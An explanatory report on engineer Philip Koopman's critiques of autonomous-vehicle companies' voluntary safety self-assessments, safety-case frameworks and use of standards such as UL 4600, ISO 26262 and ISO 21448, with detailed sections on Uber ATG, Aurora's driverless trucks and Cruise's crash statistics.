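# Philip Koopman's assessments of autonomous-vehicle companies' safety reports and safety frameworks

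## Voluntary safety reports and the standards Koopman judges them by

Companies that develop autonomous vehicles (AVs), which a computer drives without needing human supervision, publish reports about their own safety. In the United States these reports are voluntary, and each company decides what goes into its own. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has commented on them since 2018. He has a stake in the matter because he was the principal technical contributor to UL 4600, a 2020 standard for judging an AV company's safety argument. In 2019 he was also co-founder and chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, which helps companies make autonomous systems safer (Koopman 2019, author's note). If the industry took his advice, more companies would use the standard he helped to write, and firms like Edge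 Case would probably find more customers.

### The voluntary safety self-assessment

In September 2017 the US Department of Transportation and its road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued guidance called *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*. In it they set out 12 "safety elements" and recommended that companies publish a report, called a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), on how they deal with each one.

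Seven of the elements, which NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe at length, concern how the system drives and how it fails:

- system safety, meaning the overall design and validation process;
- the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which the system is supposed to work;
- detection of objects and events, and the response to them;
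- fallback to a safe state when something goes wrong;
- validation methods;
- the interface between the vehicle and people;
- cybersecurity.

The other five are crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education and compliance with traffic law.

NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* shows companies the level of detail the agency had in mind by working through one element, crashworthiness, for a fictitious four-seat vehicle. Nearly every entry is a summary of something, such as crash simulations, benchmarks for testing, or the ways the design might reduce injuries to pedestrians. A company could fill in every line without publishing any test results. Companies can also choose the format. Some put up a web page and others produce something closer to a printed booklet. NHTSA estimates that a VSSA takes about 600 hours to prepare and expects a company to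 publish one every three years. It has also cut its forecast of new reports from 20 a year to four.

As of August 2026, NHTSA's index of the reports, its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page, linked to 26 companies, among them the robotaxi developers Waymo, Zoox and Motional, the truck developers Aurora, Kodiak and Waabi, and the carmakers Ford, GM, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz. The agency had removed nine more, including Uber, Lyft and Argo AI, because their links no longer worked. Tesla was on neither list. NHTSA says on the page that a listing is not a federal endorsement or approval.

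Consumer groups were quick to call the reports advertising. In 2017, when only Waymo had published one, Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* likened it to a marketing brochure. Streetsblog (2018) quoted a second group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complaining of "glossy marketing brochures". Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) found that the reports vary in depth and rigour and that some still read like marketing brochures. Koopman's objection is more technical. He wants to know whether a company commits to the engineering standards for autonomous vehicles, and whether anyone independent has checked.

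### Safety cases and the three standards

Those standards contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi avoids hitting pedestrians on the streets of one city, by day and by night. The company would split that claim into smaller ones, so that a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the weak step. It would argue that the sensors detect a pedestrian early enough, the software predicts where the person will walk, the car can brake in the remaining distance, and the car stops safely if a camera fails. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as detection rates on recorded street footage, braking tests on a track, or a trial in which engineers cut the power to a camera.

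Koopman described a real example of such a weak step in a roundtable, *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021). His team had worked with a commonly used computer vision system that failed, in long stretches of slightly noisy video, to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests whom a human could easily see. A good average detection rate could hide a failure like that, and the people at risk would include road workers.

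The three standards that Koopman cites most often address different parts of the problem. ISO 26262, the automotive standard for functional safety, deals with hazards from faults in electronics and software, such as a camera losing power or a processor corrupting its memory. It assumes that engineers specify a design from the top down, then test it against that specification from the bottom up. Koopman and Marilyn Wolf, a computer engineer at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, pointed out at the roundtable that machine learning is hard to fit to this method. A network learns to recognize pedestrians from examples rather than a full written specification, so testers have no explicit design intent to test against.

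The vision system that missed the raincoats had not malfunctioned. ISO 21448, or SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards of that sort. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) distinguishes the two standards by whether the hazards come from failures or from insufficient specification or performance.

UL 4600 applies to the safety case as a whole. An assessor using it would ask whether the argument about pedestrians left out any group, such as wheelchair users, and whether evidence supports each claim. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* presents it as an umbrella under which the other standards fit. The standard does not prescribe any technology, and it lets a company skip topics that do not apply to its vehicle. It requires an independent assessor, but that person may work for the same company. The company does not have to make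 its safety case public, and the assessor can report how far the company has met the standard without disclosing what the case contains. Koopman adds that he has no formal tie to the standard's publisher beyond his vote on its technical panel, and that the publisher does not sell assessments.

A company could therefore conform fully to UL 4600 and publish only one sentence saying so. That sentence would still be useful, because outsiders cannot inspect the evidence themselves and would at least learn that someone had compared the safety argument with a public list of requirements. It would be more useful if it came from an outside assessor. At the roundtable, Koopman named conformance "with attestations from independent parties" as a basis for trust and compared it to the Good Housekeeping Seal.

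These standards matter most once no person is supervising the computer. During road tests, a safety driver in the vehicle is supposed to keep other people safe by taking over when the computer errs. For that stage, Koopman's *Automated Vehicle Regulatory Launch Page* (2021) points to a different standard, SAE J3018, which concerns the driver's capability rather than the automation's.

### Why "informed by" promises less than conformance

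AV companies often write that a standard has informed their work, or that they follow its spirit. A company could truthfully say that a standard informed its work even if its engineers read it and rejected half of it. An assessor can test a claim of conformance by checking that the company has met each requirement or recorded why that requirement does not apply.

Koopman addressed this wording in 2021, in a rebuttal of the industry's reasons for not committing to standards. All three standards already let a company leave out clauses that do not apply and depart from others through a documented decision, so a company that really followed the spirit of a standard could claim conformance to it. He sits on the US voting committees for the standards, and he wrote that he had never heard at their meetings a concrete example of a deviation that a company needed but the standards did not allow. He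 suspected that the vague wording gives companies cover for cutting corners, but he also acknowledged that lawyers may just dislike committing a company to anything it is not required to do.

That second explanation limits what a vague sentence can show, and Koopman has sometimes claimed more than that. At the 2021 roundtable he said of the standards that many developers "won't commit to following them in any substantive way" and that at least one, which he did not name, claimed to follow some unspecified better method. The public record can support a statement like that. A few months later, Koopman wrote in the abstract of a keynote talk, *Trust & Governance for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2022), that with few exceptions companies do not follow the standards at all. Published reports cannot establish that, since a company may follow a standard without saying so.

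The 2021 rebuttal also addressed other reasons, including some companies' claims that their internal standards are better than the published ones and that the published ones cost too much. Koopman replied that a stricter standard ought to cost more to meet, so it is hard to hold both positions. Others fear that standards will freeze the technology, but none of the three standards tells a developer which sensor or algorithm to use. Koopman answered those who would rely on vehicle tests alone that a test covers only a narrow set of conditions, so it can serve only as a spot check on engineering that has to come first. On trade secrets, he observed that disclosing how often safety drivers fall asleep might embarrass a company but would reveal nothing about its software.

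These are good replies to the reasons as he reports them. They leave open how much conformance improves safety, since a company could complete every required process and still field a car that crashes too often. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) gives conformance a narrower role, as one of six conditions for acceptable safety and a way to justify a prediction before crash data can. They put human driving in the United States at roughly one death per 74 million miles, at a time when robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. With so few miles, much of the available evidence was the quality of the engineering process. The argument is strongest when a company launches and weakens as its mileage grows.

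William Widen, the co-author of that paper, is a law professor at the University of Miami. He and Koopman had earlier made the case against the industry in a law journal. *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (Widen and Koopman, 2022) argues that the industry's efforts to win public trust have created concern instead. It compares the conduct of certain companies with common sense and with published ethics guidance, including a model process from the engineering body IEEE. In the longer abstract, Widen and Koopman write of "trust destroying practices" and advise the public not to take the promised benefits at face value. Their first remedy is compliance with engineering standards. They would also stop basing law on SAE J3016, the scale of automation levels, and apply J3018 to every test vehicle, whatever level its maker claims. Widen had given an example of poor disclosure at the 2021 roundtable,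 where he said that Aurora, as he read its stock-market filing, did not tell investors how safe the vehicle had to be before the company removed the safety driver.

### Slogans, and what Koopman would have companies publish

Koopman has used VSSAs in his talks to make a point about marketing. A slide headed "Sold Based on Safety" in Koopman (2023), *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, shows the reports of Ford and Waymo. In Koopman (2024), *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, he grouped the safety pages of Waymo, Zoox, Cruise and Motional under the slogan "Safety is our #1 priority", and put Ford's 2021 VSSA on a slide about sustainable trust. He identifies no error in Ford's or Waymo's report in these slides, and they are not a verdict on either company's engineering.

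In a 2026 essay, *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman argues against "safety first" slogans, using Cruise's June 2023 safety page as his example. No company puts safety before its own survival, he argues, and few passengers would pay $1,000 for a robotaxi ride that is marginally safer than a $20 trip with a human driver. Because the public knows this, people hear public relations when a company repeats "safety first" after an embarrassing crash, and the company loses credibility even if its engineers take safety seriously. Koopman would have the company say instead, "We are committed to transparently meeting the safety requirements of all our stakeholders." Those stakeholders include cities and other road users, who may care about problems that fatality statistics don't capture, such as a robotaxi parked across a firehouse driveway.

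A reader commented under the essay that the sentence is too long and sounds like corporate speak, and that aviation, an industry Koopman often holds up as a model, uses "safety first" too. The reader also asked where society should set the bar. Koopman has given several answers. In 2021 he said he had once put the required safety at 10 to 100 times that of human drivers. Notes from his March 2023 talk record a factor of 100, made up of a factor of 10 for uncertainty about performance and another factor of 10 for harm that shifts from one group of people to another. By July 2023 he was advising companies to promise only that they do no harm. These positions are compatible if the large factors are engineering margins and "do no harm" is a public promise, but his work gives companies no single number to meet.

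He has been more definite about disclosure. On July 26, 2023, Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a House committee that AV companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety. The next day he listed on his blog, in a post that now sits below *My Automated Vehicle Safety Prediction for 2024* (2023), what a company should do to explain a safe release to the public:

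1. Follow the industry's safety standards and disclose independent checks of conformance.
2. Choose the metrics that will prove safety in advance, so that nobody can pick flattering ones afterwards.
3. Report results against those metrics every month.
4. Show that it fixes known problems, including disruption to other road users, instead of expanding in spite of them.
5. Publish the lessons it has learned in a generic form.
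6. Show public benefits other than safety, again with regular figures.

A company that followed NHTSA's template exactly would satisfy none of the six. NHTSA says it never meant the VSSA to do so. In its supporting statements, it describes the report as a high-level summary that helps to build public trust and lets a company present its approach without giving up intellectual property. It adds that no single standard exists for measuring how a company handles a safety element. That was a fair description when Axios' *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars* (2019) reported that several groups had announced rival principles and methods in one week, including UL 4600. Since 2021, Koopman has held that the field needs no single standard because the three fit together.

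Part of Koopman's criticism is of NHTSA's design, and it would be unfair to blame a company alone for a thin report when the agency asked for a summary. But the same NHTSA document gives reasons to expect more. States that require a permit for AV testing or deployment review a company's VSSA before issuing the permit, which gives a summary meant to build trust a large role in permitting. NHTSA also encourages companies, under the first of its 12 elements, to adopt industry standards, including those for functional safety. A company could plainly state there that it conforms to those standards without revealing trade secrets.

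NHTSA has twice moved closer to Koopman's list. According to the notes from his March 2023 talk, the agency proposed in December 2020 to require both industry standards and a safety case. In his May 2024 slides, he described that proposal as inactive. The later plan, AV STEP, would be voluntary. Participating companies would give the agency extensive operating data and a safety case validated by an independent expert, and in return they could apply for special exemptions from vehicle rules. When the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International described the plan, the rule was still pending and NHTSA's leaders had not indicated whether they would finish it.

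## Uber ATG's 2018 safety report and the framework continued by Aurora

Koopman has examined Uber's safety report more closely than any other AV company's. In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, whom Uber called a Mission Specialist, was behind the wheel. Uber stopped its self-driving programme for nine months, according to Quartz (2019).

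In November 2018, Uber ATG published its VSSA, *A Principled Approach to Safety*, and a review of its safety culture that it had commissioned from the law firm LeClair Ryan. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018), the reviewers recommended a safety management system, better safety training and stronger leadership on safety.

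### Koopman's 2018 review

Koopman reviewed these documents on his blog the same month. He wrote that he had generally avoided criticising companies' safety reports because everyone was still working out what they should contain. About 90% of companies had not published any, so he gave Uber credit for publishing at all. But Uber's testing had killed someone, and he thought this called for closer scrutiny.

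He also argued that a reasonable test programme should have no deaths. A small fleet drives so few miles that even average human drivers would be unlikely to have a fatal crash over the same distance. At one death per 74 million miles, the US figure that Koopman and Widen later used, human drivers would have about a 1 in 74 chance of causing a death in a million miles.

Koopman called Uber's material perhaps the most thorough set of safety reports yet, and hoped that companies would begin to compete on how much they disclosed. He liked the emphasis on safety culture, the concrete goals for each of Uber's five safety principles, and the detail on what Mission Specialists do and how Uber trains them. He noted that their job gets harder as the computer improves. Uber also discussed hardware quality at some length, but Koopman could not tell how far it had applied ISO 26262 to life-critical functions,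 such as handing control back to the Mission Specialist.

Most of his criticism concerned the later stage, when Uber would take the Mission Specialists out of the cars. He found the pages on system safety mostly aspirational. He could not tell from them how Uber would prove that its cars were safe to deploy, other than by driving them until failures seemed rare enough. Uber planned to collect unexpected situations on public roads and teach the system to handle each one. But a rare hazard may never turn up during testing, and Koopman did not believe that such road tests and simulations were enough. Uber said it was working on a safety case, which he called an excellent idea, but he saw nothing in the documents that looked like a formal one.

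Koopman criticised the software development process most harshly. Uber's diagram of it emphasised fixing bugs that engineers found in testing. It had no boxes for requirements, architecture or design, and none for software quality assurance, which monitors whether developers follow their own process. One box read "peer review", with no indication of the method or how much code was reviewed. Koopman wrote that no other industry would accept the process as drawn for life-critical software. Requirements matter because a test compares what the software does with what it should do. If nobody has written down how the car must behave near a stopped school bus, a tester may not check it, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

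Koopman acknowledged that Uber might have had these steps and not drawn them, or might have planned to add them before removing its Mission Specialists. His criticism of the report is therefore solid, but any conclusion about Uber's engineering is tentative.

Koopman made a similar point about perception, the part of the system that recognizes objects. Uber explained how its cars used perception but not how the company would validate it, apart from road tests and possibly some simulation of scenes the cars had already encountered. A vision system that overlooks people in high-visibility vests, like the one his team later described, could pass those checks if the test routes had few road workers. He added that other developers also said little about validating perception.

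Uber was more specific about a planned backup computer, which it said it would develop taking into account ISO 26262 and MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C code. Koopman could not find the same statement about the main control software. If the omission reflects Uber's practice, it is a serious gap, because a backup helps when the main computer stops working but does much less when it runs normally and makes a bad decision.

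Overall, he put Uber on a par with other developers in the safety of its road testing, and said that many of his criticisms applied to them too. He asked Uber for:

- periodic report cards on whether it was carrying out its safety plans and the reviewers' recommendations;
- figures on how well Mission Specialists did their job, including how often they got distracted;
- better safety metrics than miles driven and disengagements, the occasions when automated driving ends and a person takes over;
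- an independent monitor inside the company;
- an external advisory board with expertise in autonomy and software safety, as well as in safety culture;
- a public, high-level version of the safety case, with an external evaluation.

The crash strongly supports the request for distraction figures. BTW Media, drawing on the federal investigation, reports that Uber relied on the operator when an emergency exceeded the limits of automated braking. About five months before the crash, Uber had merged two operators' duties into one job, and it rarely reviewed the cabin video that could have exposed distraction. Uber could have produced the figures from those recordings.

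Uber had promised better driving metrics. It had sponsored a report by the research organisation RAND that separates leading measures, such as compliance with traffic laws, from lagging ones, such as collisions. But as the Eno Center for Transportation observed, Uber cited RAND's examples without fully developing a way to measure its own performance.

### From Uber's framework to Aurora's

In July 2019, Uber partly met Koopman's last request by publishing a safety case framework, which set out the claims that its safety case would have to support but not the evidence for them. The framework began with the claim that Uber's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and divided it into smaller claims about the vehicle, the people and the company. Quartz reported that Uber wanted the rest of the industry to adopt the framework, and that anyone could borrow and modify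 it.

Engineers on a system safety mailing list were discussing the framework within a week. Thomas (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, objected that Uber had not come close to the hard questions of how safe is safe enough and what evidence would prove it. He wanted Uber to work out one difficult goal, such as cybersecurity, in enough detail to show how Uber would meet it. Hunter (2019) replied that Uber had meant to publish only the first layers, and that it was good to have them in public, although they lacked supporting strategy and context.

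Hunter then found a possible problem in the cybersecurity branch. Uber claimed that over-the-air updates would shorten the time its cars were vulnerable to attack, but he pointed out that an update can itself threaten safe operation. Outsiders can catch this sort of mistake from the claims alone. Thomas's objection still stands, though, because they can't tell from the claims whether Uber could meet its cybersecurity goals.

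Taguchi and Ishikawa (2021) checked the framework more formally in *Experimental Conformance Evaluation on UBER ATG Safety Case Framework with ANSI/UL 4600*, comparing it with UL 4600, the standard Koopman helped to write. This kind of evaluation can look for required topics that are missing from the framework's claims, but it cannot establish that Uber's cars had an adequate safety case, because UL 4600 also covers evidence, which the framework left out.

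Uber issued a revised version in July 2020, and Aurora then acquired ATG. Nat Beuse, who had presented the framework to the press as Uber's head of safety, was Aurora's vice president of safety when Aurora (2021) published its own framework in August 2021. Its top claim was nearly identical to Uber's. Aurora called itself the only AV company "currently operating" to have shared such a framework, a description that excludes ATG.

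Aurora divides the top claim into five principles, which Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, explain as follows:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal driving, when everything works.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when something breaks, such as a sensor or a tire.
- **Continuously improving:** the company finds and resolves anomalies that could affect safety.
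- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, including cyberattacks.
- **Trustworthy:** the public can have confidence in the company as well as in its vehicles.

There are hundreds of further claims below these, according to Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101*. Claim G3.1, under "continuously improving", is that "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety." Hard braking is one such indicator. A single hard stop may be good driving, but if the trucks start braking hard more often, something may have changed and Aurora would investigate. Aurora might support G3.1 with its braking records and an audit of what its engineers did when the rate rose.

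The framework shows that Aurora thought of monitoring, but not how often the trucks brake hard, how large a rise prompts an investigation, or whether anyone has ever carried one out. Aurora published the top four levels of claims in 2021 and was developing the evidence internally. Beuse and Lieu write in their paper that "a claim without evidence is baseless" and that every company building this technology should openly share its safety case, but Aurora has shared only the outline of its own.

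Aurora does use the framework internally, deriving a separate safety case from it for each kind of operation. For tests with a person at the wheel, the safety case includes claims about hiring, training and monitoring that person. For driverless trips, Aurora drops those claims and adds others, such as that the truck can bring itself to a safe stop after a fault. Beuse and Lieu note that UL 4600 deliberately excludes supervised road tests of prototypes, so Aurora had to write its own claims for them.

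Another claim, G5.1.1.1.3, is directly relevant to Koopman's dispute with the industry over standards. It commits Aurora to keep reviewing the industry's current standards and best practices and to document its "adherence" to them, but it names no standard. Beuse and Lieu defend this as flexibility, because Aurora can retire an outdated standard without rewriting the argument. That is sensible for an internal document that has to last for years, but the claim gives the public only weak assurance, since a company could satisfy it by documenting that it follows very few standards or practices. Aurora could keep the flexible wording and publish a list of the standards it currently conforms to.

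### Koopman's maturity levels

Beuse and Lieu cite Koopman once, for a blog post on what people mean when they call an AV safe. In it, Koopman (2022), in *Maturity Levels for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes seven levels, inspired by Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. From the bottom up, they are:

1. Basic driving: the vehicle gets through something like a funding demonstration without hitting anything.
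2. Defensive driving: it avoids risky situations, as an expert driver would.
3. Hazard analysis: engineers have also studied technical malfunctions and forced exits from the intended operating conditions, but may leave hazards that are expensive to fix to a human driver.
4. Functional safety: they have added redundancy and dealt methodically with technical faults, for example by conforming to ISO 26262.
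5. SOTIF: they have dealt with unknowns, gaps in the requirements and the peculiarities of machine learning, for example by conforming to ISO 21448.
6. System safety: they have looked beyond driving to the whole life of the vehicle and used a safety case, as in UL 4600.
7. Just safety culture: the organisation keeps improving its work on all the other levels without resorting to blame.

Koopman expects companies to climb these levels one after another, because a company short of cash will care more about its next demonstration than about safety over the vehicle's lifetime. He argues that a company needs all seven at once to succeed at scale. He was less sure of the order. For instance, established carmakers typically take up functional safety early, while in his experience other companies do not.

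Koopman does not rate any company on the scale. Beuse and Lieu cite the post when they say that voluntary standards now cover several safety topics, but they do not rate Aurora on the scale either.

### Aurora's reports of 2022 and 2025

In Aurora's 2022 self-assessment, its third VSSA, chief executive Chris Urmson pledged not to launch the company's driverless trucks until their safety case was complete. The fourth, *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, came out shortly before the launch, when the company was "on the verge of closing" the safety case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston.

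In 2021 Koopman objected to the kind of language Aurora uses about standards, although he did not single out Aurora. In 2022 Aurora committed to "reviewing, interpreting, and applying" relevant standards and listed UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as applicable. In 2025 it described safety processes "drawing from" the two ISO standards and again listed UL 4600 as applicable. It also said it had internally assessed its conformance to standards and best practices from bodies such as SAE and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. It did not say in those passages that it conforms to any of the three standards Koopman cites most often.

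Aurora was much more definite about its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and address hazards in its operations. It says the system conforms to an AVSC document, and in June 2024 it hired the inspection company TÜV SÜD to check. Over two months, the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees. Aurora reports that they verified the system's effectiveness and found that the company exceeds industry guidance. This is close to what Koopman asks for, since Aurora claimed conformance to a named document and had outsiders test the claim. However, the audit covered how Aurora manages safety and did not establish whether its argument that the trucks are safe is sound.

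Both reports name kinds of safety metrics, such as system faults, reaction times and distance from other road users, without giving values. The 2025 edition also describes Aurora's simulations of fatal crashes that involved human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. Aurora concluded that its system would have prevented all 29 crashes started by a vehicle the system could have been driving. If the simulations are accurate, this is good evidence that the system avoids some deadly human errors, but it cannot show how often the system would make its own errors on trips that human drivers complete without trouble.

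"Closing" a safety case also involves judgment. When the system fails a test of a requirement, Aurora's engineers identify the risk, and a Safety Review Board of senior leaders decides whether to resolve, reduce or accept it. A closed safety case therefore means that Aurora's executives have found the remaining risk acceptable, and outsiders do not learn which risks they accepted.

Since 2021, Aurora has had an external Safety Advisory Board that meets monthly. The 2025 report lists five members, including a former head of NHTSA, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and a former Boeing chief pilot. Koopman had asked that Uber's board include experts in autonomy and software safety. Aurora's short descriptions of its members mention experience in crash research, regulation, trucking and aviation, but not in autonomy or software safety.

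### The driverless launch and Koopman's comments

Axios reported that Aurora's safety case was 99% complete at the end of January 2025, but outsiders could not tell from that figure what remained or how hard it would be. On May 2, Awan (2025) reported in *Aurora begins commercial driverless trucking in Texas* that the company had started regular driverless deliveries in Texas after closing the safety case.

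Less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Urmson (2025) wrote that the truck manufacturer PACCAR had requested this because its vehicle contained certain prototype parts. He said an observer who had been riding in the back on some trips would move to the front but would not operate the truck. Urmson maintained that the change was not needed for safety, citing the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed.

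Aurora had judged the whole truck safe enough to drive itself, but PACCAR, which built the truck, still wanted someone in the driver's seat. PACCAR may have been more cautious than Aurora, so its request does not show that the safety case was wrong. Because the evidence was unpublished, the public could not tell whose judgment was better.

Beuse (2025) says in *Guiding the Industry* that Aurora has since closed safety cases for several further releases. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the company launched those trucks in July 2026. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, says Aurora had driven 440,000 autonomous miles as of June. That is still far too few miles to measure a rate of fatal crashes.

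Koopman appears to have published no assessment of Aurora's framework or safety reports, and no comment on the launch or on the observer's move. His closest remarks are in an Associated Press article about Aurora and its competitors, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Tractor-trailers with no one aboard?* (2024). He agreed that self-driving trucks could in theory be safer than human-driven ones, because a computer does not get distracted or impaired, but warned that the computers would inevitably make errors. He also wondered how the companies would balance safety against cost with billions of dollars at stake. From what he had seen, he thought they meant to do the right thing, but said "the devil is in the details". He said that no federal regulations specifically covered autonomous vehicles, so the companies would decide when their trucks were safe and regulators would judge them only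 afterwards.

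## Cruise's safety reports and crash statistics

Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began driverless trips in San Francisco in 2021 and started charging for rides in June 2022. That November it published a Safety Report. Koopman, who has worked with GM, appears to have made no public comment on the report, but he did criticise the safety management system (SMS) and crash statistics that Cruise cited as evidence of its safety.

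### The 2022 report and the "rigorous" SMS

*How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* (Wessling, 2022) summarised the report for a robotics trade site. Cruise said its safety management system, a framework also used by companies in aviation, nuclear energy, and oil and gas, covered the whole company and gave employees a way to report safety concerns. Cruise also had an Independent Safety Review Board of four outside experts. It released its robotaxis first with a test operator at the wheel and later without one, usually with shorter hours and in a smaller area. Both stages included simulations, track and road tests, and approval meetings. Cruise moved on to riskier conditions as it met its performance targets.

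Wessling also wrote that Cruise's cars had driven nearly five million miles, and 500,000 driverless miles "without any major incidents". That depends on what counts as major, since a driverless Cruise car had crashed while turning left earlier in 2022, injuring people in both vehicles, according to Brad Templeton's *Cruise 'Recalls' Robotaxis After Crash, But The Recall Is The Wrong Mechanism*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) records that Cruise recalled the software, which ran in up to 80 vehicles, in August.

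Koopman had questioned the SMS months before the report came out. In April 2022, San Francisco police stopped an empty Cruise car that was driving at night without headlights. Cruise blamed human error and said it had fixed the problem. *Cruise Stopped by Police for Headlights Off* (Koopman, 2022) listed possible explanations: the software had a defect, engineers had never considered that the light switch could be off, a technician had skipped a check before the car went out, or Cruise had no SMS at all. Koopman thought the skipped check most likely, and it worried him because technicians presumably also check things like sensor calibration and the software configuration.

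Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the company applied its SMS "rigorously". He argued that an SMS directs resources to the greatest risks, which for Cruise were encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. He said one car briefly without headlights was very unlikely to hurt anyone.

Koopman welcomed the news that Cruise had an SMS, which GM's 2018 VSSA for Cruise had not mentioned. But he pointed out that headlights also warn people to get out of the way of a car that has failed to detect them. He also thought a company that shrugs off lapses in minor procedures will eventually have a serious one. He conceded that if this was the only such lapse and Cruise's staff reliably completed their other checks, then "OK, stuff happens", but Vogt had given no figures on that.

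Those figures matter because you can't tell much from a single lapse about how often a company makes them. Suppose technicians make 20 checks on each of 30 cars every night. A company that misses one check in 10,000 will still miss about 22 a year, while a company that misses one in ten will miss about 22,000. Either could send out a car without headlights. Koopman was right to ask for the compliance rate, but he could not infer it from one traffic stop.

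In the second incident, also in April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a fire at about 4 a.m. met a garbage truck that was blocking its lane. A driverless Cruise car in the oncoming lane pulled over and stopped without leaving enough room to pass, and the engine got through only after the garbage truck's driver moved the truck. City officials said the incident slowed the response to a fire that caused injuries and property damage. Cruise told Wired that its car had yielded correctly and contacted remote assistance, and that the engine could move forward about 25 seconds after encountering the car. The AI Incident Database reproduces Wired's report.

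Koopman argued that an SMS should lead a company to change its operations after an incident like this. He wanted Cruise to put safety drivers back in its cars until they could handle emergency vehicles as well as a proficient human. He argued that Cruise could keep testing the same software and that the only cost would be the drivers' wages. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road, and Koopman wrote "I'm not seeing it" about the company's "rigorous" SMS.

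This is a better test than the headlights because it concerns Cruise's response to a known hazard. Still, Koopman could not see what the company had changed internally, and it might have reduced the risk without bringing back the drivers. The later record is stronger evidence. The City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (August 2023) described Cruise cars still obstructing emergency responders and failing to yield to them. That month a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on. An ambulance took away the car's passenger, whose injuries Cruise believed were not severe, according to Fortune (2023). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then told Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise was driving many more miles by then, so some increase in incidents was likely, but the hazard had been public for over a year.

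### What the crash figures counted

In spring 2023, Cruise (2023) published the safety record of its first million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco. It claimed that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a similar environment, 92% fewer in which its car was the "primary contributor", and 73% fewer with "meaningful risk of injury". In July it ran a newspaper advertisement on the theme that humans are terrible drivers. Koopman replied that month in the blog post that also listed what companies should disclose.

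Koopman first objected that Cruise's bar charts used a baseline for comparison that Cruise had not published. Readers knew only that the human drivers came from a study of ride-hail cars in San Francisco and had at least one collision about every 20,000 miles. They could not check who the drivers were or how the researchers had counted crashes.

He also objected that Cruise undercounted injuries by charting the risk of injury instead of actual injuries, although one of its crashes had already hurt several people. The chart does undercount injured people, since a crash that hurts four counts once. But the injury-risk category can also include crashes that hurt nobody, so it does not necessarily make Cruise look better. Cruise had reported only one collision with injuries, far too few for a reliable rate, and a broader category was a reasonable substitute if Cruise defined it consistently.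 Cruise at first defined it as a crash that required medical examination or treatment. In September it switched to a measure of severity, with a threshold of about 5 mph.

Koopman objected most strongly to Cruise's use of "primary contribution", which it assigned to its car only if the car had contributed more to the crash than the other party. A car that was 49% responsible would therefore count as not responsible at all. He argued that much of road safety comes from compensating for other people's mistakes, and that a company should never publish only the crashes it caused.

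In a hypothetical town, human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles and are mainly at fault in five. A robotaxi has 12 crashes over the same distance and is mainly at fault in two. In the other 10, it brakes for no obvious reason and somebody hits it from behind. The company could truthfully advertise 60% fewer at-fault crashes, although people who share the road with its cars would be in 20% more crashes.

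In Cruise's left-turn crash, the other driver was doing more than 40 mph in a 25 mph zone and went straight on from a turn-only lane. Cruise said the police held that driver responsible, but according to Templeton, Cruise's car had also made a mistake. The filter would remove this crash, the only one with a reported injury in the first million miles.

In Cruise's defence, it had also published the figure for all collisions, so readers did not have to rely on the filtered one. It said that studying how its cars contributed to collisions helped it find improvements, and it changed its software after the left-turn crash even though the police had blamed the other driver.

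### The human baseline

In September 2023, the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) published the baseline study, conducted with GM and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Ride-hail drivers had driven 5.6 million miles in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018 in cars that recorded crashes. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports one crash per 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles. According to Wessling's list, the lead author, Carol Flannagan, was also on Cruise's safety review board, so the study was not fully independent of the company.

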